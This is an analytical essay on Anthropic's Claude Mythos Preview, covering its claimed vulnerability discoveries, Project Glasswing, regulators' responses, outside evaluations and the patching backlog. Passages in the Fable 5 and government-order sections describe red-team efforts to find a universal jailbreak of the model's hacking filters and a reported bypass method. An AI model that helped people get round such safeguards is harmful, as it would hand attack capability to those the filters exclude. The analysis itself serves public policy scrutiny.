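On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that it said could find and exploit thousands of software flaws, and withheld it from general sale. Very few outsiders could test the claim, whereas anyone could confirm the Heartbleed flaw within minutes when OpenSSL disclosed it in 2014. Banks and governments had to decide how to respond to Anthropic's announcement before they could check whether the company was right.

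### The announcement

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that Mythos Preview found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and describes three discoveries. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, let attackers crash any machine running it. Another flaw went undetected for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, although automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the machine. The software's maintainers had already fixed all three problems.

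Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws in their own code and in open-source code before attackers got a similar model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, gave $4 million to open-source groups and promised a public report within 90 days. In terms of the three clocks, Anthropic was trying to lengthen H, the time until the harm, and help defenders shorten R, the time a response needs.

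Anthropic said it hoped to offer models this capable to everybody once it had safeguards that would block their most dangerous outputs. This condition for lifting the restriction was vague, because the company did not say what test the safeguards had to pass or name anyone outside the company to judge the result.

### What outsiders could check that week

Outsiders could examine the fixed flaws, but there were few of them. VulnCheck, a security company, thought it odd that Anthropic's research publicly named only one entry in the standard catalogue of software flaws when Anthropic claimed to have found thousands.

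For many flaws that had no fix yet, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash of the details, which is a short code that readers can't turn back into the original text. If Anthropic publishes the details later, readers can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company had them in April. Until then, the hash is no evidence that the flaw is real or serious.

The partners knew more, and some had been using the model for weeks. But Tech Brew reports that they had asked for and signed confidentiality agreements, and that Anthropic only later let them share findings with other companies and the public. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped" and wanted to know under what conditions the model had found the flaws and how much people had helped. Anthropic said the model had found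 nearly all of them by itself, but nobody outside could confirm that.

Anthropic also had a lot to gain. It planned to charge partners for the model once their free credits ran out. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May, and it then filed for a stock market listing (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It was also fighting the Pentagon in court over being labelled a supply-chain risk, so it benefited from looking useful to national security.

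The three examples were good evidence that AI could find old flaws in carefully tested software. They were weaker evidence that this model was much better than earlier ones, because a company might get similar examples by running an older model on enough code and publishing the best results.

Anthropic had more evidence than anyone else, and restricting the model was a sensible first response to it. The company could loosen the restriction at any time, but nobody could undo the thefts if criminals got the model first. Some of the harm from the restriction fell on security teams that Anthropic had not selected. Small hospitals, for example, run much of the same software as large banks, but they had to wait for somebody else to find the flaws in it.

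### The bank briefings

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met the heads of five of the largest American banks, including Goldman Sachs and Citigroup. JPMorgan's chief executive couldn't attend, but his bank already had the model. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) first reported the meeting three days later. Its sources said the officials wanted to make sure banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were protecting their systems.

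The Bank of Canada met the country's main lenders on 10 April. The Bank of England was planning to meet bank and insurance executives, according to a Telegraph report that Bloomberg cites.

Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, defended the American meeting on television. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that he said the bankers were in town that day anyway. He also said Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had tied a general release to its own safeguards and had not mentioned officials' approval, so in the first week the company and the White House were describing different conditions for ending the restriction.

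Warning the banks was a good decision even if Anthropic was probably exaggerating. The meeting took little of anyone's time, and the obvious precautions would also protect a bank against ordinary hackers. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, for instance, advised companies to invest in detecting threats. Critics said that other models could already find these flaws. If they were right, banks had another reason to prepare, because the danger already existed.

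But Bessent and Powell invited only the largest banks, which can best afford their own security experts. Anthropic's announcement was public, so smaller banks could read the basic warning. They may have missed something important that the officials said at the meeting, but the government has not published an account of it.

### The objection to an unrecorded warning

Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's student at Cornell Law School, objects to the way the officials gave the warning. He writes in *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's Notice & Comment blog, that the meeting produced no rules, written record or public statement. The executives left without knowing what, if anything, the law now required of them.

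Shah describes three legal claims that could follow from the warning if hackers later attack one of the banks. Shareholders could sue the directors for ignoring a red flag, because Delaware courts expect boards to have a system for noticing serious warnings and acting on them. Investors could claim that the bank's public filings left out a risk its chief executive knew about. The Federal Trade Commission, or a private plaintiff using its standard, could argue that the bank's security was unreasonable given the warning. No court has decided whether a private warning from two such senior officials counts as a red flag, and there is no official record of what they said.

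He wants financial regulators and the federal cybersecurity agency to issue joint guidance that would do four things:

1. Describe in advance what would justify a meeting, such as a credible assessment that a model is much better at finding or exploiting flaws than earlier technology.
2. Say which institutions must attend, including some in energy and healthcare.
3. Require officials to send those who attended a confidential written summary.
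4. Require each institution to give the summary to its board's risk committee and record how it responded.

Officials have reasons not to keep a written record. Lawyers can demand it in a lawsuit, and it may limit what officials can do next time. Shah replies that each bank's lawyers are already writing their own versions of the meeting, which the officials can't correct.

Shah's case for a written summary is convincing, mainly because officials can write it after the meeting, so it need not delay an urgent warning. The summary would be more useful if officials also recorded who produced the evidence and who checked it. His first condition requires a credible assessment but doesn't require anyone besides the developer to make it, and on 7 April the main assessment was Anthropic's own. The attendance rules are less convincing, because officials who must first assemble dozens of chief executives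 may warn them too late.

### The first outside tests

Britain's AISI had been measuring AI hacking ability since 2023, so it already had suitable tests when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. This preparation shortened E, the time until useful evidence arrives.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles of this kind, which no model could solve before April 2025. The second is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

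The simulated company had no security staff defending its network, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The result was therefore less informative for a large bank than for a small business with old software. The model also failed to finish a second simulation, involving industrial equipment, though a stronger version of the model later completed it in three of ten attempts.

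On 22 May, an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla, for example, had fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

Anthropic had also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. People at Anthropic or at security firms working with it checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model rated as serious, and found that about 91% were real and 62% were both real and serious. That is a low rate of false alarms for a search on this scale, but the checking was not fully independent.

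### The change of course in June

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) announced that the project was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare providers. It also said that a general release would need highly robust safeguards that neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Anthropic says in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that it had been improving its safeguards for months and that they were now good enough. Separate AI systems check each request, and an older, weaker model answers those about hacking or most topics in biology and chemistry. Anthropic tuned the filters cautiously and expected them to block some harmless requests. Vetted partners got the same model without the hacking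 filters, under the name Mythos 5.

Bloomberg's headline *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is slightly misleading, because Fable 5 still had cyber capabilities behind its filters. Its safety depended on how hard the filters were to bypass. Outside hackers working for rewards spent over 1,000 hours on them without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that makes a model behave as if it had no safeguards. However, AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test.

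Replacing the ban on general access with filters on a few subjects was reasonable, because most customers wanted the model for other work and over 95% of sessions never triggered a filter. But the company announced that the safeguards were ready only a week after saying they didn't exist, and it had no public standard for judging them. If it had published a rule in April that outside testers must fail to find a universal jailbreak after a stated number of hours, people could have judged whether AISI's partial success should delay the release.

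The release also provides some evidence on whether the April restriction was marketing. Anthropic charged less than half as much for Fable 5 as for Mythos Preview, and planned to remove Fable 5 from subscriptions after two weeks until the company had enough computing capacity. Anthropic may therefore have been unable to serve everyone in April, in which case withholding Mythos Preview lost it fewer sales than outsiders might assume.

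### The government order

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they were and even if they worked for the company. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to make sure it complied.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a way around Fable 5's filters. By its account, the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix any flaws. A demonstration of the method had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that applying this standard to every company would halt nearly all new releases.

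If that account is right, the order prevented very little harm, because anyone who wanted the same help could use another model. But if officials had evidence of a much broader jailbreak, a short suspension was well worth the disruption. The public can't tell whether the order was justified, because the only detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted the suspension lifted.

The government acted quickly and loosened the order in stages, ending it on 30 June. But the order restricted access by nationality, which makes more sense for a leak of secrets than for a faulty filter, since American criminals can use a jailbreak too. The order also cut defenders off from Mythos 5. Officials did not publish a condition for ending it. Bove reports that the Commerce Secretary's explanation was that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

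Anthropic promised afterwards to let federal agencies test new models before release. It also proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, with an agreed response to each level, and said it would work on this with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale could become a proper trigger for action if people outside these companies helped to set the levels and a named official had to act on them.

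### How large was the jump?

On 11 June 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, published a review titled *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* It separates two abilities that an attacker needs. The first is finding a flaw, and the second is exploit development, which means working out how to use the flaw to crash a program or take control of it.

Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, which mostly measure exploit development, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they had seen results for an early version of Mythos Preview, or for tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

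At the usual pace of progress, a model this good at exploits would have appeared around November 2026, with the full interval running from July 2026 to May 2027. That gives a rough idea of how much time the restriction could gain for defenders. It fits fairly well with Anthropic's own forecast of 2 June that many competitors would have similar models in 6 to 12 months.

The review is less independent of Anthropic than it looks. Much of the jump came from four sets of tests. Anthropic created one and supported the development of two others, and only AISI's simulated attacks came from a separate organisation. The scores may still be right, but new tests that no developer had helped with would be valuable.

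Epoch AI could not tell how large the improvement in finding flaws was. At 21 major organisations, the number of newly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but these organisations had also begun spending far more on looking for flaws. To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the spending, someone would have to give Mythos Preview and an older model the same budget and the same unfamiliar code, and compare how many real flaws each found.

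The critics' best evidence is about finding flaws. flyingpenguin (2026), a sceptical security blog, describes a tester who used two older Anthropic models and one model with published weights to reproduce a Mythos finding and discover new flaws. Another tester produced eight findings in two minutes for 75 cents, and two of them matched Anthropic's examples. People had already checked curl, a program for transferring data, with several AI tools before its maintainers got five reports from Mythos Preview. Only one of the five was a real security flaw, and it was minor.

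Reproducing a published discovery is easier than making it, because the tester already knows which software to examine. And curl was an unusually hard test, since other tools had already removed the easier flaws. Still, these results make it likely that older models could have found many of the Glasswing flaws if someone had paid to run them.

Schneier goes further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*. He calls the project "a fantastic PR move" and says it is simply untrue that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. The evidence doesn't support that certainty, and his claim doesn't address exploits, where the improvement is clearest. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin, who had made an alarmed video about the model, put the chance that people had overstated its hacking abilities at 50%. That estimate seems fair for finding flaws but too high for exploiting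 them.

Defenders of the restriction can make their case even if the model's abilities were predictable. Zvi, in *Claude Mythos #3*, argues that Mythos Preview was roughly what one should expect from a larger model, but that it had crossed a threshold at which hacking ability became dangerous enough to make Glasswing necessary. Whether a model has crossed that threshold is the right question for a decision-maker, because the expected damage depends on what attackers can do with the model, not on whether it arrived early. IAPS, a policy research group, likewise points out in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) that models had already shown sophisticated hacking abilities in 2025, and concludes that governments should act urgently.

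flyingpenguin drew the opposite conclusion and advised companies not to pay extra for Mythos or reorganise their work around it until someone had verified the claims independently. It set 6 July, the end of Anthropic's 90 days, as a date for looking again. This was good advice about buying a product, and having a fixed review date made it better than most calls to wait. It would have been poor advice about installing security updates, which companies needed whichever model had found the flaws.

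### Whether attacks increased

So far there is little sign of the wave of attacks that people feared. According to VulnCheck (2026), attackers exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI help (1.3%) in the first half of 2026, about the same rate as for all flaws. The 14 included only one of the 126 Glasswing flaws in the public catalogue. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) concluded that the threat level had not changed. Recorded Future (2026), a threat intelligence company, found that most attackers who used AI in that period used it to improve existing methods.

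These figures don't show whether the restriction was necessary, just as a quiet New Year didn't show whether the Y2K preparations were. Attackers didn't have Mythos Preview, so their behaviour is weak evidence about what they would have done with it. The public launch of GPT-5.5 did not lead to a catastrophe, which is more informative. But GPT-5.5 was considerably worse at writing exploits, so its launch is evidence only that a somewhat weaker model was safe to release.

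### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

The time gained by a restriction is useful only if defenders use it to fix flaws. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the company's count of open-source flaws in May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the count for November. Both counts include flaws of every severity.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
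| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share known to be fixed | 6% | 12% |
| Not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of fixed flaws doubled, but the number not known to be fixed almost tripled. Between those dates, maintainers received about 149 reports a week and fixed about 23. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

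The true position is probably better than this, because Anthropic misses some fixes that maintainers don't announce, and some of the reports were wrong or trivial. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's detailed list about five months into the project. Anthropic had withdrawn 245 findings, more than the 202 it listed as fixed. Its dashboard showed 421 fixes when the list showed 202. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers only 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells advice on which flaws to fix first, but anyone can check his arithmetic against Anthropic's list.

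These figures also leave out fixes that partners such as Mozilla made to their own products. Companies can assign paid staff to such work, while many open-source maintainers are volunteers. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

Anthropic could have foreseen much of this. Its initial offer included free use of the model worth up to 25 times the $4 million it offered open-source groups, although people had known since Heartbleed that such projects lacked staff. The $4 million was more useful than a similar amount of extra scanning would have been, because there were already more flaws than maintainers had time to fix. The company said in June that it would gradually move its support from finding flaws to fixing them, and it is hard to see why it didn't plan this from the start.

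How much Glasswing helped depends on which flaws remain. If maintainers fixed the few hundred flaws most useful to attackers, the head start was valuable despite the backlog. Outsiders can't check this yet because Anthropic, with good reason, withholds the details of most unfixed flaws.

### The November outages

Hurried fixes can cause damage too. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a series of failures between 11 and 17 November. Microsoft's email stopped working, a network fault grounded flights across the United States for over four hours, and JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) also had problems. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the failures were connected or caused by a cyberattack.

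The NSA's failure was the only one that officials blamed on security patches. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had not restarted as expected after staff patched PHP, a programming language that many websites use. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several other sources who agreed. The agency's internal network for classified messages was disrupted for three days, but *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports that intelligence work on the Middle East at the agency's Georgia site did not suffer.

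The outages are less clearly connected to AI. Grantham-Philips and colleagues say that AI helped to find the PHP flaws, but Matishak (2026), in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*, wrote on 18 November that this was still unknown. None of them credits Mythos Preview. Microsoft traced its own outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, and said AI was not the cause. It did not say what the fix was for. The outages are therefore evidence that patching can be disruptive, but very little evidence that Anthropic's April warning caused the disruption.

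They do show why a bank or agency shouldn't install every patch at once. Suppose a patch has a 2% chance of causing an outage that costs $2 million, and a week of testing would reduce that chance to 0.5%. Testing then saves $30,000 on average. If an attack through the flaw would cost $5 million, the organisation should test first only if the chance of such an attack during that week is below 0.6%. (These numbers are invented.)

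For most flaws the chance is probably lower than that, since attackers exploited only about 1.3% of the AI-found flaws against anyone in half a year. For a public website running PHP after a worldwide alert, the chance could easily be higher, so the owner should patch at once and accept the risk of an outage. The NSA's network was internal, so outsiders may have had no direct way to attack it, which would have left time for testing. Whether the NSA was too hasty depends on how exposed the network was and how much testing its staff had done, and the agency has not disclosed either.
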